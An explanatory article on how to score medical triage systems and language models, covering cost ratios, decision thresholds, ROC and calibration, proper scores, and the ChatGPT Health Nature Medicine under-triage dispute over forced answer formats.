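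A triage system that misses few people overall can still concentrate its misses in one group, and a single cost ratio won't show that. According to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, hospitals received 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients without a trauma team in 2023, and 38 of the 254 died. All but two of the dead were over 64, and all but one had been injured in a low-energy fall. Under-triage was also more common among women (29.7%) than men (21.7%). Some of the elderly patients might have died even with a trauma team, and Fuller and colleagues note that the benefit of specialist trauma care is less certain at older ages.

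Delay is easier to measure than avoidable death. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients at 21 emergency departments in northern California who had bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the main artery from the heart), or a major heart attack caused by a blocked artery. By the study's definition, nurses had under-triaged 37% of them. The times below are minutes after arrival, adjusted for age, vital signs, symptoms and other differences.

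| Condition | Event | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Doctor orders a scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| | Doctor orders a drug to lower blood pressure | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| | Patient leaves the department | 142.6 | 150.3 |
| Torn aorta | Doctor orders a scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| | Doctor orders a beta-blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| | Patient leaves the department | 295 | 359 |

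(The summary at the start of the paper attributes the two drug delays to the wrong conditions.)

For bleeding around the brain, the extra 2.4 minutes before a scan probably don't matter, as Sax and colleagues acknowledge. The drug delay is longer, but doctors don't know how much lowering blood pressure helps these patients. The extra hour for a torn aorta is more worrying. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a tear near the heart die for each hour after symptoms begin. If under-triage caused the whole delay and surgery started an hour later, the delay would kill roughly one in 50 to 200 of these patients. The true figure could be lower, because patients with unusual symptoms are harder to diagnose whatever level the nurse assigns. It could also be higher, because the study would have missed anyone who died before a doctor made the diagnosis.

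For heart attacks, under-triage made less than a minute's difference to when doctors ordered the main tests. All the hospitals limited the harm from under-triage with a protocol under which nurses quickly arrange an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for anyone who might be having a heart attack. The typical order came within five minutes of arrival whether or not the triage level was right.

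There is no equally quick test for a torn aorta, and Sax and colleagues warn that giving top priority to everyone who might have one would overwhelm the department. The same triage mistake can therefore delay one patient's care by an hour without delaying another's at all. A cost ratio for a triage test needs to specify the condition, how busy the hospital is and what staff will check next, because a ratio that suits heart attacks on a quiet night could be badly wrong for torn aortas, or for any patient after a bombing.

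## From a cost ratio to a threshold and a score

Suppose a hospital has decided that missing an urgent patient is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. A triage nurse thinks the man in front of her has a 15% chance of needing urgent care. If she treats him as urgent, there is an 85% chance of a false alarm, so the expected harm is 0.85 false alarms. If she asks him to wait, the expected harm is 0.15 × 10, equivalent to 1.5 false alarms. Treating him as urgent has the lower expected harm, so she should do that even though he probably doesn't need urgent care.

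In general, if p is the probability that a patient is urgent, treating the patient as urgent is better whenever

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It equals 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so a cost ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

| Cost ratio | Treat as urgent if the probability is above |
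|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Each cost is how much worse an error is than the right decision for the same patient. Missing a patient who would have died anyway therefore adds nothing to the cost of a miss.

The ratio applies only to borderline patients, whose risk is exactly one in eleven. Among them, there are ten false alarms for each real case. Most flagged patients have a higher risk, so a hospital with a ratio of 10 should see fewer than ten false alarms per real case overall.

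When the department fills up, each false alarm does more harm and the ratio falls. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 20%, so the man with a 15% risk should wait, even though neither he nor the nurse's estimate of his risk has changed.

### Discrimination and calibration

The rule needs a probability, and many triage systems can supply one, or at least a score that rises with urgency. Each threshold on that score produces an operating point, which is a pair of error rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of non-urgent patients wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right, because the system finds more of the urgent patients but also raises more false alarms.

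The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area measures discrimination, or how well a judge ranks patients regardless of the threshold.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A system is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to be urgent. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated system doesn't change the ranking, so the ROC curve and its area stay the same. But a hospital that applies the 9% threshold would then make everyone with a true risk between 9% and 18% wait. Conversely, a system that gave every injured patient in the English ambulance study a 3.1% risk of major trauma would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish between patients.

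Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to fix. If a hospital knows that the stated risks are half what they should be, it can double them or halve the threshold. But changing the threshold won't help if the system doesn't give urgent patients higher risks than other patients.

Researchers often compare systems by the area alone, which isn't enough to decide which one to use. Suppose two systems label patients only as urgent or not urgent, and we test both on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are urgent.

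| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 95% | 40 | 45 | 0.775 |
| System B | 100% | 55% | 0 | 405 | 0.775 |

System B finds 40 more urgent patients than System A but raises 360 more false alarms, or 9 for each extra patient found. It is therefore better only if the cost ratio is above 9. At a ratio of 20, System A does more than twice as much harm as System B. Both systems would be rated "moderate" on the scale that Gianola and colleagues use for trauma tools.

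*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler problem, which Hand pointed out in 2009. For a calibrated system, the area can be read as an average of the harm done at many different thresholds. But those thresholds come from the system's own scores, so two systems tested on the same patients are judged with different mixtures of cost ratios. The weight given to a missed cancer therefore depends partly on which system is being tested.

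The area is more useful when staff have to fill a limited number of places. If a hospital has four free operating theatres and sends in the four highest-ranked casualties, the number of theatres sets the threshold, and the result depends on the ranking. Flores and colleagues recommend the area for decisions of this kind when the number of places isn't known in advance. They recommend scores based on costs for decisions that staff can make one patient at a time.

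### Scores that weigh the errors

In the formulas below, "found" means urgent patients whom the system treated as urgent, and "missed" means those it didn't.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | (ratio × missed + false alarms) / all cases |
| Net benefit | (found − false alarms / ratio) / all cases |
| F-beta | (1 + β²) × found / [(1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false alarms] |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 − (average squared distance from the reference level) / (the average expected by chance) |
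| Brier score | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if urgent and 0 if not |
| Log loss | Average of −log(probability given to what actually happened) |

Expected cost is the most direct score. It assumes that harms add up, so the fiftieth false alarm does as much damage as the first. That is roughly true in a quiet department but false after a bombing. It also assumes that the test has the same mix of patients as the place where people will use the system.

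With a cost ratio of 1, expected cost is the error rate, so choosing a system by its accuracy means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Few people would defend this for triage, but it is the usual practice in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and the area under the ROC curve was the most common at the third, a health conference.

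Net benefit contains the same information as expected cost, and at any given ratio the two rank systems identically. Its advantage is that the units are easier to understand. It gives the number of urgent patients found, after a deduction for false alarms, and doing nothing scores zero. Gianola and colleagues explain it with a threshold of 0.2, at which a trauma centre accepts four false alarms to find one severely injured patient. Each false alarm then cancels a quarter of a patient found. (They print the weight as 4:1, which is the same odds upside down.)

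A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table below gives net benefit at a few thresholds, calculated from the counts given earlier for Fuller and colleagues' tools. The figures are per 1,000 injured patients, 31 of whom have major trauma.

| Tool | Ratio 10 (threshold 9%) | Ratio 16 (6%) | Ratio 40 (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATTS specific | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| MATTS balanced | 5 | 10 | 15 |
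| MATTS sensitive | −1 | 7 | 16 |
| Alert for everyone | −66 | −30 | 7 |
| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tool is best at one of the three ratios. At a ratio of 10, the sensitive tool is slightly worse than no alerts, because its 235 false alarms outweigh the 22 patients it finds. An ROC curve would not show this, because the tool ranks patients much better than chance.

Net benefit depends on the mix of patients as much as expected cost does. Gianola and colleagues found that a French tool called TRENAU had the best net benefit curve for adults when the standard was an injury severity score above 15. Its specificity was only 41%, but its sensitivity was 92% and 46% of the patients in that study were severely injured. At a threshold of 0.2, its net benefit works out at 344 per 1,000 patients, barely better than the 326 for sending everyone to a trauma centre. With the same sensitivity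 and specificity among the English ambulance patients, its net benefit would be −114. Net benefit also depends on the reference standard. When the standard was death in hospital, the New Trauma Score came out best instead.

F-beta is common in machine learning, usually with β set to 1 (the F1 score). Setting β to 2 is meant to favour finding cases. Although β² multiplies the misses in the formula, it is not a cost ratio, because the trade-off between the two errors also depends on the system's current score, F. The number of extra false alarms that exactly offset one more patient found is (1 + β²) / F − 1. With β = 2, that is about 5 false alarms for a system that scores 0.8, 9 for one that scores 0.5 and 19 for one that scores 0.25. The weakest systems can therefore add the most false alarms per extra patient found without lowering their score.

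Weighted kappa is the usual score when there are several urgency levels. It corrects for chance agreement, as ordinary kappa does, and the quadratic version counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. The direction of an error doesn't change its weight, so sending a level 2 patient to the waiting room as a level 4 counts the same as rating a level 4 patient as level 2.

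*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) shows this effect. It gave 11 language models the same simulated conversations between triage clinicians and patients, built from real emergency department records, and asked for an Emergency Severity Index level. Claude Fable 5 had the highest weighted kappa, 0.517, and gave 41% of patients too low an urgency. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest under-triage rate, 34%, but ranked seventh by weighted kappa. Someone who cares mainly about missed urgency could reasonably object to that ranking, although a low under-triage rate proves little on its own.

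### Averages over thresholds

The Brier score and log loss are called proper scores because a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Both are averages over many cost ratios, a result that Flores and colleagues trace to work from the 1960s. Neither formula contains an explicit cost ratio, though, and people often take the scores for neutral measures of accuracy.

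The Brier score is proportional to the average harm across all thresholds from 0 to 1, with each threshold counting equally, when costs are scaled so that a false alarm at threshold t costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. (These are the costs for which t is the right threshold.) If the system gives an urgent patient a probability p, the patient has to wait at any threshold above p and counts as missed. Adding up the cost of the miss over every threshold from p to 1 gives (1 − p)² / 2, which is half the squared error. A non-urgent patient with the same probability is a false alarm at every threshold below p, and adding up those costs gives p² / 2, which is again half the squared error.

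Half the Brier score's weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is treated as worse than a miss, which almost nobody believes about trauma patients. If sensible ratios for a decision lie between 5 and 50, the thresholds lie between 2% and 17%, and 85% of the score's weight falls on irrelevant thresholds. Assel and colleagues made this objection in 2017 and recommended net benefit at particular thresholds instead.

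Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. It gives equal weight to cost ratios between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and between 100 and 1,000. This suits decisions in which a miss could be catastrophic, but log loss gives just as much weight to the inverse ratios, at which a false alarm is the catastrophic error. A single confident mistake can also dominate the result, since the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite.

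Flores and colleagues accept the objection to the Brier score but draw a different conclusion from it. People rarely know the exact cost ratio when they choose a system, and the ratio varies between users, so using a score at one fixed threshold assumes more knowledge than anybody has. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging over only the thresholds that someone could plausibly defend, such as 5% to 20%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 4. They provide versions of the Brier score and log loss that do this, and software to calculate them.

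This is an improvement, because the argument should be about what range of ratios is reasonable. But an average still has to weight the ratios within the range. If every threshold from 5% to 20% counts equally, half the weight falls on thresholds between 12.5% and 20%, which correspond to ratios from 7 down to 4. Someone who thinks the true ratio is about 15 could therefore get the wrong recommendation, even though the range includes 15. It is more informative to report which system is best in each part of the range and at what ratio the best system changes.

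### A more accurate model that costs more

AcuityBench, the set of urgency questions described earlier, shows how this works with real models. Linzmayer and colleagues had models choose one of four levels of care for each of the 527 clear cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 85.3% of cases, over-triaged 7.7% and under-triaged 7.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 79.3%, over-triaged 18.2% and under-triaged 2.5%.

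Gemini therefore makes 105 more false alarms and 46 fewer misses than Opus per 1,000 cases. Dividing 105 by 46 gives a break-even ratio of about 2.3. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 cases, counted in false alarms.

| Cost ratio | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 207 |
| 2 | 219 | 232 |
| 3 | 290 | 257 |
| 10 | 787 | 432 |

The less accurate model does less harm once a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would put the ratio for medical emergencies well above that, and at those ratios a ranking by accuracy puts the more harmful model first.

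In the same calculation for all 12 models, only three have the lowest cost at any ratio. Each of the other nine is at least as bad as one of those three on both kinds of error. The last row of the next table is for a policy of telling every patient to go to the emergency department immediately, which under-triages nobody but over-triages the 50.3% of cases that aren't emergencies.

| Cost ratio | Lowest cost |
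|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | GPT-5-mini |
| 0.2 to 2.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 2.3 to 13 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Above 13 | Everyone to the emergency department |

This is much more useful than a ranking of the models. Readers who know only that the ratio is between 3 and 10 can pick a model without settling on an exact number. If they think the ratio is 20, they can see that no model did better on these cases than giving the same answer every time.

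However, these boundaries would all be different in real use. Half of the clear cases are emergencies, a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom. If the kinds of cases the models under-triage were five times rarer relative to the ones they over-triage, the break-even ratio between Opus and Gemini would rise from 2.3 to about 11, and the ratio at which it makes sense to send everybody to hospital would rise from 13 to about 64. Anyone applying a break-even ratio elsewhere has to recalculate it for the patients they expect.

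The boundary also depends on how the models answer. When they replied in ordinary conversation instead of choosing a level, Gemini was more accurate than Opus and had fewer misses. Opus's errors would then do less harm overall only if a false alarm were about twice as bad as a miss.

### Missing by one level or by two

These calculations ignore the size of an error, so telling a patient with a heart attack to see a doctor tomorrow counts the same as telling them to stay at home. When the levels are ordered, an error of two levels is usually worse than an error of one, and there are several ways to include that in the cost.

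The simplest method is to multiply the penalty for each error by the number of levels by which the rating is off. Suppose a system gives a patient a 35% chance of being level 2, a 40% chance of being level 3 and a 25% chance of being level 4, and each level of under-triage is 3 times as bad as a level of over-triage.

| Level assigned | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.90 |
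| 3 | 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 × 6 + 0.40 × 3 = 3.30 |

Level 3 is the most likely, but level 2 is the best choice. When costs grow in proportion to the number of levels an answer is off by, the threshold from the start of this section applies at every boundary. A ratio of 3 gives a threshold of 25%, and the chance of level 2 or worse is 35%, so the patient should be assigned level 2. A system that always gives the most likely level treats all errors as equally costly.

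Researchers sometimes use cruder rules, and the choice of rule can decide the result. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools on 10,030 emergency encounters from a US hospital database. One tool used GPT-5.2 to do the whole task from a prompt. The other used a statistical model to choose the urgency level and a language model to handle the wording. The study compared both tools' outputs with the Emergency Severity Index level in the patient's record.

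| | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Too urgent | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Not urgent enough | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| "Acceptable": exact or one level too urgent | 86.1% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.2 is clearly better, though the "acceptable" figure makes it look better than it is. That figure gives zero weight to over-triage by one level. Based on the number of patients at each level, a tool that assigned level 2 to every patient would have an acceptable accuracy of 87.8%, higher than GPT-5.2's. It would under-triage only 11.8% of patients but over-triage 39.6%. If each error counts once, however many levels off it is, this tool would do less harm than GPT-5.2 whenever under-triage is weighted more than about 8 times as heavily as over-triage.

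Some of this is due to the sample. All the patients were admitted to hospital, and only 43 of the 10,030 had a recorded level of 4 or 5, so a tool that never used those levels lost almost nothing. The recorded levels also came from nurses who could see the patients and had their vital signs, while the tools had neither advantage.

The two tools differ more in how far they under-triage patients than in how often. Of the 1,185 patients recorded as level 1, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 67% and the statistical model 85%. But GPT-5.2 put only 1.9% of them two or more levels too low, compared with 45% for the statistical model. The study also used a smaller set of written cases, including a man in his sixties with back pain, weak legs and bowel incontinence, which together can mean that something is pressing on the nerves in the spine. In all 20 runs, GPT-5.2 identified a possible serious spinal cause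 and assigned level 2 instead of 1. The other tool's questions covered these symptoms, but it never recorded a positive answer, diagnosed low back pain and assigned level 3.

Zhu and colleagues report this well, giving the share of patients whom a model under-triaged by at least one level, by at least two, and by at least three. A patient missed by three levels counts in all three rates, so adding the rates gives the average number of levels missed per patient, which is what a penalty proportional to distance requires. For the level 1 patients above, the first two rates add up to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 1.30 for the statistical model. Readers who think the second level of a miss matters much more than the first can give the second rate more weight before adding.

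In the researchers' own test, the models' ranking depended on the error rate used. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had fewer large misses than several of the open models. Every model had a high overall under-triage rate, from 34% to 62%, but the researchers took each model's answer to be the level it gave the highest probability. Some of those errors might disappear if they instead applied a threshold that reflected the costs to the models' probabilities.

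That would work only if a model's probabilities reflected how likely it was to be right, and for many models they don't seem to. Zhu and colleagues looked at severe misses, in which a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Among models with at least ten severe misses, most were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe misses. For the others, no rule of the form "if unsure, choose the more urgent level" would catch the patients in most danger.

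In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how informative confidence scores can help. They trained a smaller, specialised system on hospital records to give an urgency level and a confidence score, and to pass uncertain cases to staff. On one dataset, it under-triaged 9.6% of all patients. When it kept only the 80% of cases in which it was most confident, it under-triaged 4.7% of those. Staff still have to triage the other 20%, who are likely to be the hardest patients, so a full evaluation would include staff errors on those cases.

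### Near misses and cost tables

A definition of sensitivity that counts near misses as successes can hide almost any amount of under-triage. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models on 200 invented fever cases based on statistics from Nigerian primary health centres. For each case, a model could choose to treat the patient at the centre, refer them to a hospital the same day, or refer them immediately. An earlier version of the benchmark counted an emergency as safely handled unless the model kept the patient at the centre. All three models scored 100% on this lenient measure.

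The strict measure counts only "refer now" as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 23%. It told 77 of the 100 emergency patients, who had conditions such as meningitis and sepsis, that a referral later in the day was soon enough. The lenient measure is still valid, because being sent to hospital today is much better than being sent home, but it should be reported alongside the strict one.

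Gabriel and Olawuyi also assign a cost to every combination of right answer and given answer. For what they call a balanced setting, the costs are these:

| Right answer | Treat here | Refer today | Refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

A table like this is more flexible than a ratio. Here, missing an emergency by two levels costs 20, more than the two one-level misses combined (8 + 5), and the first step away from "refer now" costs more than the step from "refer today" to "treat here". But someone has to defend six numbers instead of one. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their numbers illustrative.

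The paper reports a different winner in each of three settings. Referring everyone immediately had the lowest cost where missing an emergency is catastrophic and hospitals have room, Llama 3.1 8B did where hospitals are nearly full, and Llama 3.3 70B did in the balanced setting. The balanced result appears to be a mistake. The paper gives a cost per case of 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B, but applying the printed costs to the published error counts gives at most 0.90 for Sonnet and at least 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Sonnet should have come first.

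The broader conclusion doesn't depend on those figures. If every error counts once, Llama 3.1 8B does better than the other two models when a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. Llama 3.3 70B does best when a miss is about 0.5 to 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and Sonnet does best from 1.6 to 7.5. Above 7.5, it is better to refer everyone now. As with AcuityBench, half of the cases were emergencies, which makes referring everyone look better than it would at a real health centre.

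### Can performance justify a ratio?

Qiang and colleagues tried four cost ratios when training their system, penalising each level of under-triage 1, 2, 3 or 5 times as much as a level of over-triage. They chose 3 as a practical trade-off between predictive performance and the two kinds of error. The results below are for the larger of their two datasets. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

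| Ratio in training | Macro-F1 | Under-triage | Over-triage | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 13.0% | 12.6% | |
| 2 | 0.743 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.734 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 2.1 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the five urgency levels. It barely changes up to a ratio of 3 and then drops, which seems to be why they stopped at 3. But F1 gives no special weight to under-triage, and it is highest when the two errors count the same. That makes it a poor basis for choosing the ratio, which should reflect how much worse one error is than the other.

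Even if a miss is 3 times as bad as a false alarm, the version trained at 5 is a better choice than the version trained at 3. When every error counts once, the errors of the version trained at 3 are equivalent to 43.9 false alarms per 100 patients (3 × 9.6 + 15.1), compared with 42.5 for the version trained at 5. In the second dataset, the figures are 49.9 and 48.0. Counting how many levels each error is off by might change this, but on these figures anyone who thinks a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer the version trained at 5, and would want to see results for versions trained at 10 and 20.

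It helps to keep the penalty used in training separate from the cost ratio used in evaluation. The penalty is a technical setting, so developers can reasonably try several values and keep whichever works best, even if it looks odd. The ratio defines what "works best" means, so performance can't justify it. If developers could choose the ratio freely, they could often get the lowest total cost by declaring that misses hardly matter.

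The effect of a training penalty can also be mistaken for better judgment. Qiang and colleagues compare their system's 9.6% under-triage with 13.1% for a simpler model that also combines patients' measurements with clinical text. When trained with equal penalties, their system had 13.0% under-triage. It still predicted better overall than the simpler model, with a macro-F1 of 0.744 against 0.707. But nearly all of the reduction in under-triage came from the penalty, which anyone could have added to the simpler model.

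Who should set the evaluation ratio depends on who bears the harm. Sometimes both errors mainly harm the same person. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Men weigh these harms differently, and a software developer has no good reason to weigh them on their behalf. A system could state the risk and let the patient apply his own threshold.

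In an emergency department, false alarms mostly hurt other patients, who wait longer and have no say in the decision. If each patient chose their own threshold, they would all set it close to zero. So whoever is responsible for all the patients, such as a hospital or a health service, has to set the ratio, with advice from clinicians about what each error does and from the public about how much it matters. That body can also revise the ratio when the department is full, which a developer in another country can't do.

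The people who run a benchmark don't know where a system will be used, so they shouldn't set a single cost ratio. They can publish the full table of correct answers against the system's answers, so that any hospital can calculate the total cost using its own error costs and mix of patients. They can also name a range of defensible ratios, but they should do so before they see the results. On AcuityBench, choosing the ratio afterwards could make any of three models the winner.

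## How the answer format changes the error rate: the ChatGPT Health dispute

Every score so far requires each answer to fall into a fixed category. But people who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually get several paragraphs, often with advice such as going to hospital if things get worse. To score such a reply, researchers have to either make the chatbot pick an urgency level or have someone read the reply and assign one. A 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, started a dispute over how much this choice affects the error rate.

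OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, announced the study in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) and called it the first independent safety evaluation of the service. The result that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

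### Sixty vignettes under sixteen conditions

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied four details in each of the 60 versions: whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message described them as Black, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. With two options for each detail, there were 16 combinations per version and 960 responses in all.

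Every message used the same template, with instructions to rely only on the information given and to reply with an explanation of at most 150 words, a letter and a confidence percentage. The letters stood for the four levels that AcuityBench later adopted, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question. The confidence figures were almost useless for spotting errors, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

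Three of the study's authors, all physicians, independently decided the right level for each vignette, using guidelines that one of them had collected. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, while AcuityBench's physicians reached only 0.545 on a similar statistic. The vignettes were probably clearer than real patients' messages, and the shared guidelines must also have helped.

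Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level, and the other half were edge cases with two. Ramaswamy and colleagues report these results for the clear cases.

| Right level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | | 65% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
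| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes, as would any system that tends to choose the middle levels. It over-triaged in 119 responses and under-triaged in 43. When the patient could safely stay at home and the vignette had no measurements, 95% of the answers were too urgent. The headlines were based on 33 responses in the last row.

On the edge cases, 96% of the answers were at one of the two acceptable levels, but remarks from family or friends had some influence. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared each answer with the one ChatGPT Health gave in a reference condition without such remarks. The level differed in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. (The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7, from a model that compares responses to the same vignette. The raw counts give 4.5.)

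According to the abstract, most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The count is 21 out of 40, and eight of the 40 shifts happened without any remark. So between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with a remark were in that direction, which looks as much like instability as false reassurance. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers were below the lower acceptable level, so hardly any of the shifts led to under-triage. In the clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner, the remarks made no significant difference.

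### What came out in peer review

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. One reviewer noticed from a chart that only four of the clear vignettes seemed to be emergencies, and asked for the numbers. The four were two versions each of two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In response to the review, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies.

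| Scenario | Missed with measurements | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta (added later) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and all 128 responses to the textbook emergencies were right. If the original test had included the textbook emergencies, the under-triage rate would have been 17% (33 of 192) instead of 52%. The rate therefore mostly reflects the share of emergencies that were asthma attacks.

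The under-triage rate also depends on which cases the physicians classed as clear emergencies and which as edge cases. For 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, they accepted either C or D. Advice to see a doctor within two days therefore counted as correct for suspected appendicitis but as a missed emergency for the asthma attack. If the physicians had accepted C for asthma too, the original under-triage rate would have been 16% (5 of 32).

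Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that four vignettes are few, but replied that the failures were not ambiguous. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned the carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but gave it less weight than the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis responses that were wrong, it recognized the condition, described it as early or mild, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, although the guidelines treat even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency. These explanations are the best evidence for Ramaswamy and colleagues' position because they show poor reasoning as well as a wrong answer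 choice.

Two of the three reviewers also objected that patients don't write like the template messages. One suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words and assigning a level afterwards, because it might then hedge more. The authors said they needed a fixed format to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other details. They had not tested any other wording, and added the forced choice to the study's limitations.

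They did not accept that this made the result too pessimistic. In the revised text, they argue that real patients give less complete information than the vignettes do, so error rates in real use are probably at least as high. Elsewhere in the same reply, they say that whether those rates would be higher or lower needs direct testing, which is a more defensible position.

After the revision, the reviewer who had asked about the emergencies thought ChatGPT Health seemed to handle them better than the study had first suggested. This reviewer also pointed out that 960 responses make the test look larger than it is, because the variations hardly changed the answers. Another reviewer thought the proposed title, which referred to under-triage in "consumer-facing artificial intelligence", was too general. The published title names only ChatGPT Health.

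The review also led to a larger test of a separate safety feature, a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. The researchers collected 224 responses to 14 vignettes, based on seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. According to the abstract, it appeared more often when patients described no specific method than when they described one. The counts are 25 of 128 responses (20%) and 16 of 96 (17%), and nearly all of each count comes from a single scenario. The banner was clearly unreliable, but these figures are weak evidence that it worked worse for patients in greater danger.

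Little of this detail reached the public. Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade publication, reported that the chatbot failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies. That is accurate, but readers would not guess that the figure refers to four vignettes. The article also quotes OpenAI's statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered this point during the review, arguing that millions of people use such services for triage despite the disclaimer. OpenAI has also said that it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's short news summary, *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*.

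### Asthma with and without letters

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney released a partial replication. Its title attributed triage failure to the evaluation format, "not model capability". They have since added a second study and a fourth author, and they now think model capability also plays a part. The current version is titled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

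The first study tested five models on 17 scenarios. Under the original rules, the models had to answer with a letter and a confidence figure, and could not ask questions. In the other condition, they received an ordinary patient message and could reply in any format, and two language models then assigned levels to the replies. Accuracy was 63.6% under the original rules and 70.1% with ordinary messages.

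For one asthma case, the researchers changed only the answer format. Each model answered 25 times in each format, and the table shows how often it recommended the emergency department.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

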